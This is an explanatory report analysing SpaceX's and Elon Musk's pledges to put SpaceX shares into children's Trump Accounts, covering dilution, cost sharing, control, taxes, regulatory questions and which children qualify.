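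SpaceX was worth about $1.73 trillion at the closing price of $127.44 on 25 November. Dividing that value among 13.65 billion shares gives $126.79 each, 65 cents less than the closing price. Someone with 100 shares, worth $12,744, would lose about $65. The stock rose by more than $7 when the market reopened after Thanksgiving, so nobody could detect a 65-cent effect in the share price.

If SpaceX gives shares only to the 27 million accounts that held money on 1 December, the dilution falls to 0.2%.

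### How the cost divides

Musk is SpaceX's largest owner, so he also pays for much of the company's half. The table uses Lin's estimate that he owns roughly 45% of SpaceX.

| Who pays | Company share | Musk's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $4.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Other shareholders | $4.9 billion | nothing | $4.9 billion |
| Total | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion | $17.8 billion |

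These figures are based on 70 million accounts qualifying and both shares being worth $127.44 on delivery. They exclude any tax savings for the donors and any rise in SpaceX's value from customers or goodwill gained through the gift. If 27 million accounts qualified, the other shareholders would pay about $1.9 billion.

Musk's stake is the least certain input. The Korea Times reports that he held about 6.42 billion shares in June, which would be 47% of the October total. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) puts his existing stake at only about 5 billion and separately counts 1.3 billion Class B shares in stock awards. He gets a billion of those only if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The Korea Times figure probably includes most or all of these awards. If Musk owns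 only 5 billion shares, his part of the company's half falls to about $3.3 billion and the other shareholders' part rises to $5.6 billion.

The other shareholders include SpaceX employees, early investors, people who have bought the stock since June, and savers whose funds hold it.

Musk's total of $12.9 billion is about 1.6% of his estimated net worth of $824 billion. It exceeds the $9.2 billion that his October promise of one share for each of 72 million children would have cost him at the same share price. If nearly all the accounts qualify, the company's gift therefore does not reduce Musk's cost below that of his original promise. If a narrow definition of an active account left fewer than about 50 million accounts, he would pay less for both halves of the new pledge than for the old one, and other shareholders would bear part of the new pledge's cost.

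### Musk's share and his control of SpaceX

Musk's own gift does not dilute other shareholders. *SpaceX share issuance for kids complicates Tesla merger math* (Randall, 2026) points out that these shares already exist and only change hands. With 70 million accounts, they come to about 1.1% of his holdings.

Musk should not need to convert any Class B stock to make the gift, because his Class A shares would cover it about twelve times over. The voting figures on the cover of SpaceX's preliminary prospectus are consistent with this. He was to hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, including 81.1 percentage points from Class B stock. The other 1.3 points correspond to roughly 800 million Class A shares.

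The whole pledge would barely affect Musk's control of SpaceX. On the October share count, the company's gift would reduce his voting power from 82.4% to about 82.3%, and his own gift would reduce it to about 82.2%. If he gave Class B shares instead, which carry ten votes each, he would still have about 82%. Even giving away all of his Class A stock over many years would leave him with about 81%, if the share count otherwise stayed the same.

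Musk's control of the board depends even less on Class A stock. Class B shareholders elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, so Musk can choose that majority as long as he has most of the Class B votes. Both classes vote together to elect the other directors, and he has a majority of those votes too. All the children's shares from both donors would carry 140 million votes, about 0.2% of the total, while the 1.3 billion Class B shares in Musk's awards carry 13 billion.

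### Approval, registration and accounting

SpaceX published the June prospectus more than five months before it pledged any shares, so the prospectus gives the general rules for new stock but does not cover the gift. Neither Lin nor Randall reports whether or how SpaceX will register the shares, or what accounting charge it expects. Much of what follows is therefore inference from general law and accounting rules.

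#### Approval

The directors have to authorise the new shares, but shareholders do not have to vote on them. Musk holds 82% of the votes, so a shareholder vote would be a formality anyway.

Under Texas law, a company that gives away new stock must still receive at least the par value of each share, a nominal amount set in its charter. SpaceX's par value is a tenth of a cent, so 70 million shares would require $70,000. The payment can be an intangible benefit to the company, and unless there is fraud, the directors generally decide what that benefit is worth. SpaceX's board could probably meet the requirement by finding that the gift will bring the company goodwill.

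#### Registration

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public, unless an exemption applies. The law defines a sale as a disposal "for value", so a true gift does not need registration.

However, the SEC has read "value" broadly. In 1999 it took action against several small companies for offering free stock over the internet without registering it. Recipients had to sign up on the companies' websites, and some received more shares for recruiting other people. The SEC treated these benefits to the companies as value given for the shares.

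SpaceX's gift looks safer because the company has not asked families to do anything for it, and parents who claim an account deal with the government. But SpaceX might need to justify the gift to shareholders, and the more it presents the gift as a way to win future customers, the easier it becomes to argue that the company is getting value for the stock.

SpaceX could avoid the question by registering the shares. It would probably have to use the long form that companies file for an initial public offering, because the shorter one generally requires a year of public reporting.

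#### The accounting charge

US accounting rules generally require a company that makes an unconditional gift to record the gift's fair value as an expense. For 70 million shares at $127.44, the expense would be about $8.9 billion. No cash would leave the company, and its total equity would not change, because the capital recorded for the new shares would offset the expense.

The charge would still reduce reported profit. It would exceed SpaceX's second-quarter revenue and be about 16 times that quarter's loss of $541 million. If SpaceX distributes all the shares in December, the charge should appear in its fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027.

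The charge could also affect when SpaceX joins the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Randall notes that the index normally requires 12 months of trading and positive net income. Before the merger talks with Tesla, J.P. Morgan estimated that SpaceX could join no earlier than September 2027. S&P usually adds up earnings from the latest four quarters, which in September 2027 would still include the last quarter of 2026. Unless S&P made an exception, SpaceX would need enough profit in the other three quarters to outweigh the charge. Admission matters to shareholders because index funds would have to buy the stock, and J.P. Morgan expected them to buy about 10% of the publicly tradable shares.

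### The donors' taxes

The Treasury will receive the donated stock and pass it to the children's accounts. This affects the donors' taxes because the US tax treatment of gifts to the government is much more favorable than that of gifts to private individuals.

#### What existing law settles

Neither donor will owe income tax for giving away the shares. A company has no taxable gain when it issues its own stock. Musk will not owe capital gains tax on the rise in value since he acquired his shares, because a gift is not a sale. Western CPE, which trains tax professionals, puts the top federal rate on such gains at 23.8%, including a tax on investment income. At that rate, Musk would owe about $2.1 billion if he sold 70 million shares at $127.44, assuming he paid almost nothing for them, as founders often do.

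Giving the shares away saves tax only compared with selling them and giving the children cash. Musk could also avoid the tax by keeping the shares. Gerut reports that Musk has mostly held his Tesla stock and borrowed against it, selling only as a last resort.

The law also limits how much of a charitable gift each donor can deduct:

- **SpaceX:** A company can deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income for the year, and since 2026 the first 1% of that income does not count. It can carry an unused deduction forward for five years. To use all $8.9 billion, SpaceX would need between $90 billion and $100 billion of taxable income over six years.
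- **Musk:** The usual limit for appreciated stock is 30% of annual income if he gives it to the government or a public charity, and 20% if he gives it through a private foundation such as his own. He also has five years to use any excess. He would need about $30 billion of income over six years under the higher limit, or about $45 billion under the lower one.

SpaceX has been losing money, and most of Musk's wealth is unsold stock, so both donors could lose a large part of any deduction. If they used their deductions in full, which is unlikely, SpaceX would save about $1.9 billion in taxes and Musk up to $3.1 billion, and the federal government would lose that revenue.

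Gift tax is a separate tax on the donor, and it generally applies only to individuals. In 2026, the annual exclusion lets a donor give each recipient up to $19,000 without using any of a $15 million lifetime allowance. A $127 share is well below that limit, but the exclusion applies only to gifts that the recipient can use immediately. A child generally cannot take money out of a Trump Account before the year they turn 18, so contributions may count as "future interests", which do not qualify.

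The IRS's *Transfer Tax Safe Harbor for Certain Contributions to Trump Accounts* (2026) solved this problem for ordinary families in June. It lets a donor treat contributions as immediate gifts and skip the gift tax return, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The donor is an individual.
- The donor's only taxable gifts that year are cash contributions to Trump Accounts, made before the year in which the child turns 18.
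- The donor gives no child more than $19,000 in total.
- The contributions do not cause the donor to owe any gift tax or generation-skipping tax.
- The donor has no other reason to file a gift tax return and does not file one.

The safe harbour covers neither half of the SpaceX pledge, because SpaceX is not an individual and Musk is giving stock. Matz, in *IRS Issues Transfer Tax Safe Harbor on Contributions to Trump Accounts*, stresses that it protects only some contributions. He notes that the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, an association of estate lawyers, had told the IRS that contributions to the accounts were properly classed as gifts of future interests. The law firm Katten advises in *IRS Issues Transfer Tax Safe Harbor for Contributions to Trump Accounts* that donors outside the safe harbour must generally report their contributions.

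#### What remains uncertain

It is less clear whether donors can deduct the stock at all. They can deduct a gift to the United States if it is exclusively for public purposes, but not a gift to a particular person. Stock that the Treasury receives and then passes to individual children has features of both. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) invited large donors to give this way but did not mention deductions. Before the Treasury issued its September regulations, Western CPE called the tax treatment an open question and advised donors to wait for the rules.

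The donors have a reasonable case for a charitable deduction. The recipients would be tens of millions of children chosen by a general rule, so they resemble the public more than a donor's friends, and Congress wrote the Trump Account law to allow charitable gifts to large groups. SpaceX could instead try to deduct the shares as a marketing expense, which would avoid the 10% limit on its charitable deductions, but it would have to show that it expected a business return in proportion to the cost.

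The gift tax question involves more money for Musk. If the IRS treated his contribution as 70 million private gifts of future interests, nearly all of the $8.9 billion would be taxable at 40%, for a bill of about $3.6 billion. The generation-skipping tax could more than double that. It applies mainly to gifts from grandparents to grandchildren, but it also covers gifts to unrelated people more than 37½ years younger than the donor. Musk is 55, so every child receiving the shares would fall into that group.

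Musk will probably owe neither tax. It would be odd for the Treasury to invite donations of stock and then tax the donors. Gifts to charities, and to the government for public purposes, are fully deductible for gift tax, with no limit based on income, and his advisers will presumably rely on this deduction.

A smaller doubt is whether SpaceX's shareholders might owe gift tax on the company's half. Treasury regulations can treat a company's gift to a person as a gift from its shareholders, but that rule matters mostly in family businesses. The IRS is unlikely to apply it to the millions of owners of a listed company that gives stock to the government.

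### Objections from investors

Investors and analysts have raised questions about the company's half of the gift, though few of them have called it a mistake. Randall complained that SpaceX had not disclosed how many shares it would issue, so shareholders could not calculate their dilution. They do not know the exact figure, but they know it should not much exceed 0.5%, because there are only about 70 million Trump Accounts. Heavy selling of the new shares should not depress the price either, since families generally cannot sell them for years.

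A more specific concern was the proposed merger with Tesla, in which SpaceX would have paid Tesla's shareholders in stock. The two sides had to agree how many SpaceX shares to exchange for each Tesla share. Alexandra Merz, the chief executive of L&F Investor Services, wrote on X that the new shares were "an important detail in the current merger negotiation". She expected the committees of independent directors handling the talks to take them into account.

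Tesla shareholders due 100 SpaceX shares would have needed only about half a share more to make up for the dilution. The companies' talks had collapsed by 8 December, so the objection no longer matters in practice.

A stronger objection is that Musk offered in October to give away his own stock and took the credit for it. Five weeks later SpaceX, which he controls, joined in, so "shareholders help foot the bill", in the words of Lin's headline. Outside shareholders cannot outvote him, and he can choose most of the directors who decide whether the gift is good for the company. His control also allows SpaceX to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. A shareholder could sue the directors, but Texas law presumes that directors of a listed company acted in good faith and in its interests, and a challenge to a charitable gift of 0.5% of the stock would be hard to win.

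Musk's defenders can reply that he pays far more than anyone else. If most accounts qualify, that is a good answer to anyone who suspects him of shifting his own costs onto the company. But the other owners may still get nothing for their $4.9 billion.

Some analysts think the gift will benefit SpaceX. Christopher Brankin of the brokerage Mitrade Group told Reuters that it would create "a massive, long-term retail shareholder base", according to The Korea Times. Chez Anbu, head of wealth advisory at the Singapore bank OCBC, said that giving children a stake "creates a powerful narrative" about sharing the benefits of AI and space. Goodwill could be useful to SpaceX, which announced the gift hours after federal regulators approved its plan for a million satellites to house data centres in space. Astronomers oppose the plan, and opponents of data centres on the ground had just done well in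 the midterm elections.

To repay the owners in full, the gift would have to make SpaceX about $8.9 billion more valuable, or $127 for every child who receives a share. That is possible if it helps the company avoid costly regulation or persuades many families to buy Starlink, but nobody has published evidence that it will. Brankin also predicted many future clients for trading platforms, which would mainly benefit brokers like his own employer. Mark Tinker, the chief investment officer at Toscafund HK, thought the gift was probably publicity for Trump Accounts and a response to Anthropic's philanthropy.

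The market offers little guidance. Randall treats the fund manager ARK's purchase of 37,788 SpaceX shares on 26 November as a sign of confidence. The shares were worth less than $5 million, and the trade must have taken place on another date because US stock markets were closed that day for Thanksgiving. ARK had bought more than 550,000 shares the previous week, before SpaceX announced its half of the gift.

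## How a share reaches a child's account

American children can own stock, usually through a custodial account, in which an adult manages the investments until the child comes of age. Brokers will not open an ordinary account for a child alone because a person under 18 can generally cancel a contract.

A Trump Account also has an adult in charge, but two other rules were obstacles to putting a SpaceX share in one. The account is legally a type of individual retirement account (IRA), and Western CPE says an IRA can accept contributions only in cash, apart from transfers from other retirement accounts. Section 530A of the tax code, which created Trump Accounts, also restricts their money to index funds during the growth period, which ends on 31 December of the year the child turns 17.

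### The index-fund rule

The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026), a set of rules that the tax agency proposed in August, explains what counts as an eligible investment. It must meet all of these tests:

- It is a mutual fund or an exchange-traded fund.
- It tracks the S&P 500 or another index of shares in mainly US companies. For any index other than the S&P 500, regulated futures contracts on the index must also trade on an exchange, which in practice favours well-known indices.
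- The index does not focus on one industry or sector.
- The fund stays within the law's limits on borrowing and fees.

SpaceX stock fails the first test because SpaceX is a company, not a fund. A fund that held only space or AI companies would also fail because of the ban on sector indices.

The Treasury, which includes the IRS, applied these tests strictly in August. It rejected actively managed funds as "directly contrary" to the law. It also rejected funds that track several indices, because the law refers to "a qualified index" in the singular. Using its power to add criteria, it excluded funds that choose companies on environmental, social or governance grounds.

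The August proposal requires the trustee, the firm legally responsible for the account, to enforce the rule. A trustee may offer only funds it has found eligible, and it must check them at least once a year. If a fund stops qualifying, the trustee has 30 days to sell it and reinvest the money. An account that breaks the rule stops being a Trump Account or an IRA, and so loses its tax advantages.

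### How the Treasury opened the accounts to stock

Chowdhury (2026), in *Trump administration seeks SpaceX stock for children's savings program*, reported on 1 July that the White House was seeking a gift of SpaceX stock but that there were still legal questions about corporate contributions. On 2 July the Treasury announced that it would take large gifts of "readily tradable public company stock" (dpa-AFX, *Treasury, IRS To Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions For Trump Accounts*, 2026). A donor would transfer approved shares to the Treasury, which would contribute them to children's accounts on the donor's instructions.

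The announcement promised guidance but included none, so no published rule allowed an account to hold stock when Gwynne Shotwell made her pledge. Western CPE warned in August that a press release has no legal authority, and it expected the Treasury to sell donated shares and put the proceeds into index funds, so that "the child does not end up owning the founder's stock". That would have complied with the cash and index-fund rules but defeated the purpose of giving shares.

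The August proposal came next, and the IRS took comments on it until 20 October, the day after Musk's post. The Treasury said in the proposal that it expected to issue other rules on the accounts later.

According to Lake (2026), in *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*, temporary regulations that took effect on 30 September let charities put shares of publicly traded US companies into Trump Accounts, with the Treasury's approval. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the regulations as document 2026-20026. The account keeps the stock itself. The Treasury explained that donors hope the long ban on selling it will make families feel they have "a stake in the fate of the corporation".

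The September regulations also introduced automatic enrolment (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). The Treasury had rejected that idea in the spring.

### The legal argument and its weak points

The Treasury argues that donated stock does not break the index-fund rule because it is not bought with account funds. *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) describes this reasoning and tax lawyers' doubts about it.

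Section 530A requires the document that sets up each account to provide that "no part of the account funds will be invested" in anything but an eligible fund. The Treasury interprets investing funds as spending the account's money on an asset. On that reading, the rule does not apply when a trustee receives a free share.

This reading also fits one purpose of the rule, to protect a family's savings from bad investments and high fees. If SpaceX went bankrupt, the child would lose the gift but none of the money relatives had put in.

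However, the argument is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's August proposal, which requires a trustee to sell a fund that no longer qualifies, even if it was eligible when the trustee bought it. If the rule covered only purchases, there would be no reason to require the sale. The proposal therefore treats holding an asset as a form of investing in it, and an account that receives a SpaceX share also holds it.

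The ban on early sales makes the problem worse. Jane Ditelberg, chief tax strategist at the wealth manager Northern Trust, said a court could regard a requirement to hold individual shares as an investment decision. The Treasury would have a much stronger case if it let families sell the share immediately and move the money into an index fund.

The Treasury's power to make exceptions is also limited. The law lets it set additional criteria for eligible funds, which would narrow the choice of funds. That is hard to read as permission to admit an asset that is not a fund. The cash rule is less of an obstacle, because it comes from the general law on IRAs, and section 530A lets the Treasury depart from that law by regulation.

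Courts used to uphold an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, so a judge would now decide independently what "invested" means. Ditelberg would not predict the result but said "there's room for a challenge here". She also noted that state law lets people refuse property, while the federal rules do not let families decline donated stock. It is unclear which would prevail.

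A challenger could also object to the procedure, because the Treasury put the regulations into effect before the public could comment on them, which federal law normally allows only for good cause. In 2022 a federal court in Colorado set aside other temporary tax regulations for this reason.

The rules are safer from legal challenge than these arguments suggest, because few people have both a reason and a right to sue. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered some harm, and a free share harms hardly anyone. A parent who tried and failed to refuse the share would have one of the better claims. Congress could also end the dispute by adding a sentence to section 530A.

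The expiry of the temporary tax regulations may be a bigger threat than a lawsuit. Such regulations last three years, so these will lapse in September 2029 unless the Treasury replaces them with permanent ones. A young child who receives a share in December 2026 will still be unable to sell it then. If the rules lapsed or a court struck them down, the simplest remedy would be for trustees to sell the donated stock and buy index funds. The child would keep the gift's value but no longer own part of SpaceX.

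### The path of one share

According to Lake, only charities, governments and tribal governments can give stock under the September rules. SpaceX is a business and Musk is a private individual, so each will need a charity or a government body to give the shares to the accounts, although their announcements describe SpaceX and Musk as the contributors.

A single company share would therefore travel as follows:

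1. SpaceX issues the share and gives it to a charity, as part of a block of up to 70 million.
2. The charity offers the block to the Treasury and specifies which group of children should benefit.
3. The Treasury approves the gift and works out which accounts belong to children in that group.
4. The Treasury passes the shares to the trustee.
5. The trustee credits one share to each child's account.

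Musk's share would take the same path, except that he would transfer existing stock in the first step.

#### The charity

Musk could use the Musk Foundation, and SpaceX could set up its own charity or work through an existing one. Western CPE reports that Shotwell made her pledge through Invest America, a programme that came out of Brad Gerstner's campaign for children's accounts.

Using a charity would also make Musk's lock-up easier to manage. If he gave the shares away early, only the charity would have to sign a lock-up agreement, though it could not pass the shares on to the children until the lock-up ended.

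#### Who chooses the children

The donor chooses a group of children and cannot pick individuals. The law defines groups by birth year and place of residence, and a donor can also include every child with an account. A local area must have at least 5,000 account holders to qualify, according to a summary of section 530A by the legal reference site PolicyRisk. Shotwell's gift uses both birth year and place of residence.

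The law's criteria do not include whether a parent has claimed the account. If SpaceX uses "active" to mean "claimed", it will need the Treasury to find some basis for excluding children whose accounts are unclaimed.

Within the group, every child must get the same amount:

amount for each child = total gift ÷ number of children in the group

One share per child satisfies this formula only if SpaceX sends exactly as many shares as there are children in the group. If it gave 70 million shares to a group of 69.5 million children, each would be due about 1.007 shares. The group also keeps changing, because about 10,000 children are born in the United States every day and others grow too old to qualify. SpaceX and the Treasury will probably have to set a date for counting the accounts.

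Carolyn Schenck, a lawyer at Caplin & Drysdale who used to work for the IRS, said that donors of stock to Trump Accounts set the terms for what happens after the gift, as Almazora reports. This control is unusual, because a charity can normally sell donated stock whenever it likes.

#### Who holds the share and keeps the records

The Treasury runs each child's first account with help from private firms. Groom Law Group (2026), an employee benefits law firm, wrote in May that the Treasury had appointed a financial agent to help run the programme and commissioned an app solely for these accounts, while keeping control of the app and the accounts' operations. When the Treasury selects a trustee, it must by law consider reliability, customer service and cost.

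The shares will probably reach children's accounts mainly through changes to electronic records. Most listed US stock exists only as electronic records at a central depository, which tracks how much each bank and broker holds. SpaceX could send all 70 million shares there in one transfer. The trustee's firm would then add one share to each of 70 million accounts in its own records. Those records would be the children's proof of ownership, and SpaceX's shareholder register would not list the children by name.

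The trustee must report each account's contributions, withdrawals and value to the Treasury and to the child's family. These reports continue until the end of the year the child turns 17.

A family can later move the account to another firm, but rules that the Treasury proposed in March (Federal Register, 2026) would require it to move the whole account, including the SpaceX share. The new firm would then need systems for holding donated stock and preventing its early sale. Some firms may decide that this is too much trouble for a share worth about $130.

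### Contribution limits

The share will not reduce the $5,000 a year that families, friends and employers can together contribute, of which no more than $2,500 can come from an employer. An IRS notice from late 2025 divides contributions into five types, and the limit applies to only two of them:

| Type of contribution | Counts towards the $5,000? |
|---|---|
| The government's $1,000 deposit | No |
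| Gifts from charities and governments to a whole group of children | No |
| Transfers from another Trump Account | No |
| Employer contributions | Yes |
| Contributions from parents, relatives, friends and anyone else | Yes |

The law calls the second type "qualified general contributions". Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Section 530A Transfer Tax Safe Harbor* confirms that they fall outside the limit. Donated stock is in this category because it must come from a charity or a government. So parents could contribute $5,000 in cash in 2027 and their child could still receive Musk's share.

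If Musk could give the shares as an ordinary individual, they would count towards the annual limit. Two shares at $127.44 would use up $255, or about 5% of it. Few families would notice, since most accounts are still empty, but a trustee would have to reject part of the contributions from parents who give the maximum.

The limit will rise with inflation after 2027. Charitable gifts have no such limit, so the limit would not prevent Musk from keeping his promise to give another share every year.

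### The other routes open in October

In October Musk thanked Gerstner for "helping enable this", which suggests he already had Trump Accounts in mind. Trump wrote on his social network the same day that the stock would come through the accounts. Until then, Musk could have chosen several other routes. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) that there was still no detailed plan for transferring the stock.

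| Route | What 70 million children would require | Must families act first? | Could families sell at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial brokerage accounts | Up to 70 million new accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Direct registration with SpaceX | 70 million entries on its share register | They would have to supply their details | Yes |
| A trust or fund | One large shareholding and a list of children | Only to collect | No |
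| Cash | Sale of 70 million shares, then 70 million payments | Depends on the method | Not applicable |
| Trump Accounts | Very few new accounts | No | Generally not for years |

#### Custodial brokerage accounts

This is the ordinary way to give a child stock. The share belongs to the child permanently, and an adult manages it until the child reaches an age set by state law, usually 18 or 21. Western CPE notes that the money is available before the child turns 18, unlike money in a Trump Account. The family could sell the share at any time and spend the proceeds on the child.

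An adult would have to apply for each account and give the broker enough information to verify the customer's identity. Most families probably would not do this for one share. Parents had opened only about seven million Trump Accounts after the first month, even though the youngest children stood to receive $1,000. If custodial accounts drew a similar response, they would reach about a tenth of the country's children.

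#### Direct registration

SpaceX could instead record the children as shareholders on its own register, without using a broker. Listed companies hire a firm called a transfer agent to keep this register, and the agent can enter a share in the name of an adult as custodian for a child.

SpaceX does not know who the children are. It would need each child's name, address and Social Security number, and the name of a responsible adult. The IRS has most of these details but cannot give them to a private company, because federal law keeps tax records confidential. Parents would have to send in this information themselves, and SpaceX would have to check for duplicate and fraudulent claims.

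SpaceX would then have to keep in touch with 70 million registered shareholders for years. Even at $2 per child, that would cost $140 million a year. Children move often, and states eventually take custody of property whose owners have lost contact, so some families would have to reclaim their shares from the state.

#### A trust or fund

A single trust could hold all the shares on the children's behalf. SpaceX would then gain one shareholder instead of 70 million. Musk could have set up the trust without waiting for the Treasury's rules, although his lock-up would still have applied to the shares.

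A trust would only postpone the problem of finding the children. If it handed over each share at 18, it would have to identify nearly four million people a year and transfer their shares. Until then, each child would have a claim on the trust rather than own a share. The trustees would decide how to vote 70 million shares, and the trust might have to register with federal regulators as an investment company. After Musk's reply to Anthropic, it would also have been awkward for him to set up his own fund.

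#### Cash

Cash was the easiest gift to deliver. The accounts could already accept it from charities, and the Dells' gift had shown that the Treasury could distribute it to millions of children. In 2021 the Treasury also paid monthly tax credits directly to families for about 60 million children, using bank details and addresses from tax records.

To give cash instead, Musk would have had to sell about 70 million shares, which he cannot do until his lock-up ends in June 2027, and pay capital gains tax on the sale. Parents could have spent a direct payment on anything. Cash paid into a Trump Account would have gone into an index fund, leaving the child with almost no SpaceX stock.

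## Which children would receive shares

By late November 2026 nearly every child in the United States had a Trump Account, but parents had claimed only about a tenth of the accounts. SpaceX has not said whether a child with an unclaimed account will get a share. The company will give away nearly 70 million shares if those children are included, and perhaps 10 to 15 million if they are not.

| Group | Latest count | Basis |
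|---|---|---|
| Everyone under 18 in the United States | 72 to 73 million | Census Bureau estimates |
| Children with a Trump Account | Nearly 70 million | White House count |
| Children with a claimed account | Roughly 10 to 12 million | Estimate for 6 December; news reports give no official total |

The estimate for claimed accounts starts from the 7 to 8 million children whose families, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had signed up by mid-September. Parents then claimed another 3 to 4 million accounts in the days after SpaceX's pledge. The true number could be lower, because some families who signed up early may never have finished verifying their identity.

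The Treasury puts the number of eligible children at about 73.4 million. Groom Law Group's *Preparing for July 4th* reports that the rules on opening accounts would affect 73 million children in 44 million families. Both figures are close to the total population under 18, so they probably include some children who cannot have an account.

### The eligibility rule

Section 530A sets three conditions for an account, which the Treasury restated in the Federal Register in March:

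- The child must still be under 18 at the end of the calendar year in which someone elects to open the account.
- The child must already have a Social Security number.
- Someone must make that election, either a family member or guardian or the Treasury itself.

Citizenship is not on the list, although many news reports include it. Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026) describes the accounts as open to all minors who are US citizens, and Tronco also limits them to citizens. The mistake may come from confusing the account with the government's $1,000 deposit, which does require citizenship. The Treasury noted in March that the requirements for an account are less restrictive than those for the deposit, and an IRS announcement in August mentioned citizenship only as a condition for the $1,000.

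The law accepts only Social Security numbers that meet the child tax credit's definition, which covers numbers issued to citizens and to immigrants with permission to live permanently or work in the country. A child with a green card can therefore have an account. The rule excludes children who have only a taxpayer identification number, which the IRS gives to people who cannot get a Social Security number. It therefore excludes most children who are in the country illegally, though their American-born brothers and sisters usually qualify.

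The age condition excludes some people who are still 17. Anyone born in 2008 turns 18 in 2026, so nobody could open an account for them after the July launch. Roughly 2 million people who were under 18 in the middle of the year fall into this group. They probably account for much of the gap between the census estimates and the number of accounts, along with children who have no Social Security number and newborns still waiting for one.

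Section 530A does not require a child to live in the United States. An American child living abroad can have an account and might receive a SpaceX share, even though Musk promised shares to kids "in America".

### Automatic enrolment

The Treasury rejected automatic enrolment in the spring, partly because a government process could use tax information illegally, as Groom Law Group explained in May. The Treasury asked for comments on whether a state or other public body could enrol a child if the family did not.

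Almazora reports that the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million electronic application forms before 30 July, less than a tenth of the number it needed for full coverage. Officials estimated that enrollment would stall at about half of children if it depended on applications.

The temporary regulations of September authorised the Treasury secretary to open an account for every eligible child who did not have one. To avoid disclosing tax records, the Treasury used a master group trust, which keeps a separate account for each child but invests the money together. This lets the trustee trade without handling any individual's tax data. The Treasury makes decisions about each account until a parent or guardian claims it.

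The Treasury opened more than 60 million accounts this way and expects to add about 2 million for each new birth year. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so the Treasury presumably expects parents to open accounts for the rest.

#### What a parent must still do

An unclaimed account can receive only the $1,000 deposit and gifts from governments and charities. A parent still has to apply for the deposit, because the Treasury cannot do so for the family.

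A parent or guardian claims the account through the official app or website by verifying their identity and showing legal authority over the child. The trustee then transfers the balance to a claimed account or to a Trump Account at another firm. Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026) explains that relatives, friends and employers can contribute only after this step. A SpaceX share that arrived before the claim should move with the rest of the balance.

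Some children may have nobody who can easily open an account for them. Under the March proposal, summarised by the IRS (2026), the right to open one goes first to a legal guardian, then to a parent, an adult sibling and a grandparent. The Treasury asked the public who should act for foster children, orphans and wards of the state, and whether a state could do so as guardian. Automatic enrolment can give these children accounts without settling that question, but an adult still has to claim each account.

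### The rise in claims

Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts, or under 600,000, in the first week, according to *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* (Tiarsmith, 2026). On 30 November, *Michael Dell urges parents to act as 90% of 25M Trump Accounts* (Compton, 2026) reported that 90% of 25 million accounts were still unclaimed, with only 10,000 activated a day. The Dells' gift covers 25 million children, so about $5.6 billion of the gift was in accounts that no parent had claimed.

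The pace was already much higher by then. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) reported nearly 1 million claims in the five days to 1 December, according to Tronco. That is almost 200,000 a day, twenty times the rate in Compton's article, which probably dates from before SpaceX's announcement. Brad Gerstner's unofficial count of 3 million in the seven days to 6 December comes to more than 400,000 a day.

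The two periods overlap, so the counts cannot be added together. They imply that parents claimed 3 million to 4 million accounts in about ten days.

The SpaceX pledge is the most likely cause, given the timing, but parents had other encouragement. On 24 November, the day before the pledge, the head of the IRS urged them to download the app and claim their accounts. Bessent announced that Trump had personally donated to individual accounts that week, and Dell made his own appeal a few days later.

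If parents kept up a pace of 3 million accounts a week, they would claim them all in about four and a half months, before Musk's share is due. That pace is unlikely to last, because the most interested families tend to act first.

### What "currently active" means

SpaceX (2026) promised a share to "every currently active Trump Account" but did not define "active". By 8 December it had also not said how many accounts it considered active, according to Tronco. EconoTimes had warned in October, before the word "active" appeared, that the total of almost 70 million accounts was not a count of recipients.

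#### The case for including unclaimed accounts

SpaceX's release describes Musk's matching gift as part of his pledge to "every kid in America". Musk also promised two shares to every child, and CBS News described the plan the same way. If SpaceX excluded unclaimed accounts, it would leave out most of the children Musk promised to include.

Unclaimed accounts can also receive this kind of gift. *Does Your Child Have A Share Of The $6 Billion Sitting Unclaimed* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes donors' money arriving before parents have done anything. The Dells' gift worked this way, and the SpaceX gift should be able to as well if it comes through a charity.

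A narrower plan would be harder to carry out because the rules on large gifts do not let donors choose children based on whether a parent has claimed the account.

SpaceX might have used "active" only to avoid counting some children twice. The law allows a child only one Trump Account with money in it at a time, but when a parent claims an automatic account, the money moves to another account and the empty one could remain in the records.

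#### The case for excluding them

If SpaceX meant all existing accounts, it did not need to add "currently active". People involved in the programme also use similar words for claiming. Compton's article calls claims "activations", and under the government's original instructions, families who had signed up then had to activate the account by verifying their identity. A company lawyer who knew this might naturally write "active" to mean "claimed".

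Musk's post of 6 December suggests the same thing, because in it he both said the shares were coming and told parents to claim their accounts. But parents have to claim an account to manage what is in it, so his advice fits either reading.

A third possibility is that "active" means an account with money in it, which would cover the 27 million funded accounts. Neither Musk nor SpaceX has suggested this reading, and it would exclude children whose parents have claimed an account but not yet put money in it.

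The inclusive reading is somewhat more likely, mainly because it fits the existing rules and Musk's repeated promises. The wording of the release fits the narrower reading better. SpaceX could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

#### The date of the count

The word "currently" is also ambiguous. It could refer to 25 November, when SpaceX issued the release, or to the day it distributes the shares. If parents had to claim accounts by 25 November, the millions who responded to the pledge would have acted too late, and Musk would have had little reason to tell parents on 6 December to claim their accounts. A later date is therefore more plausible, and a child whose parent claims an account before the distribution will probably qualify however SpaceX defines "active".

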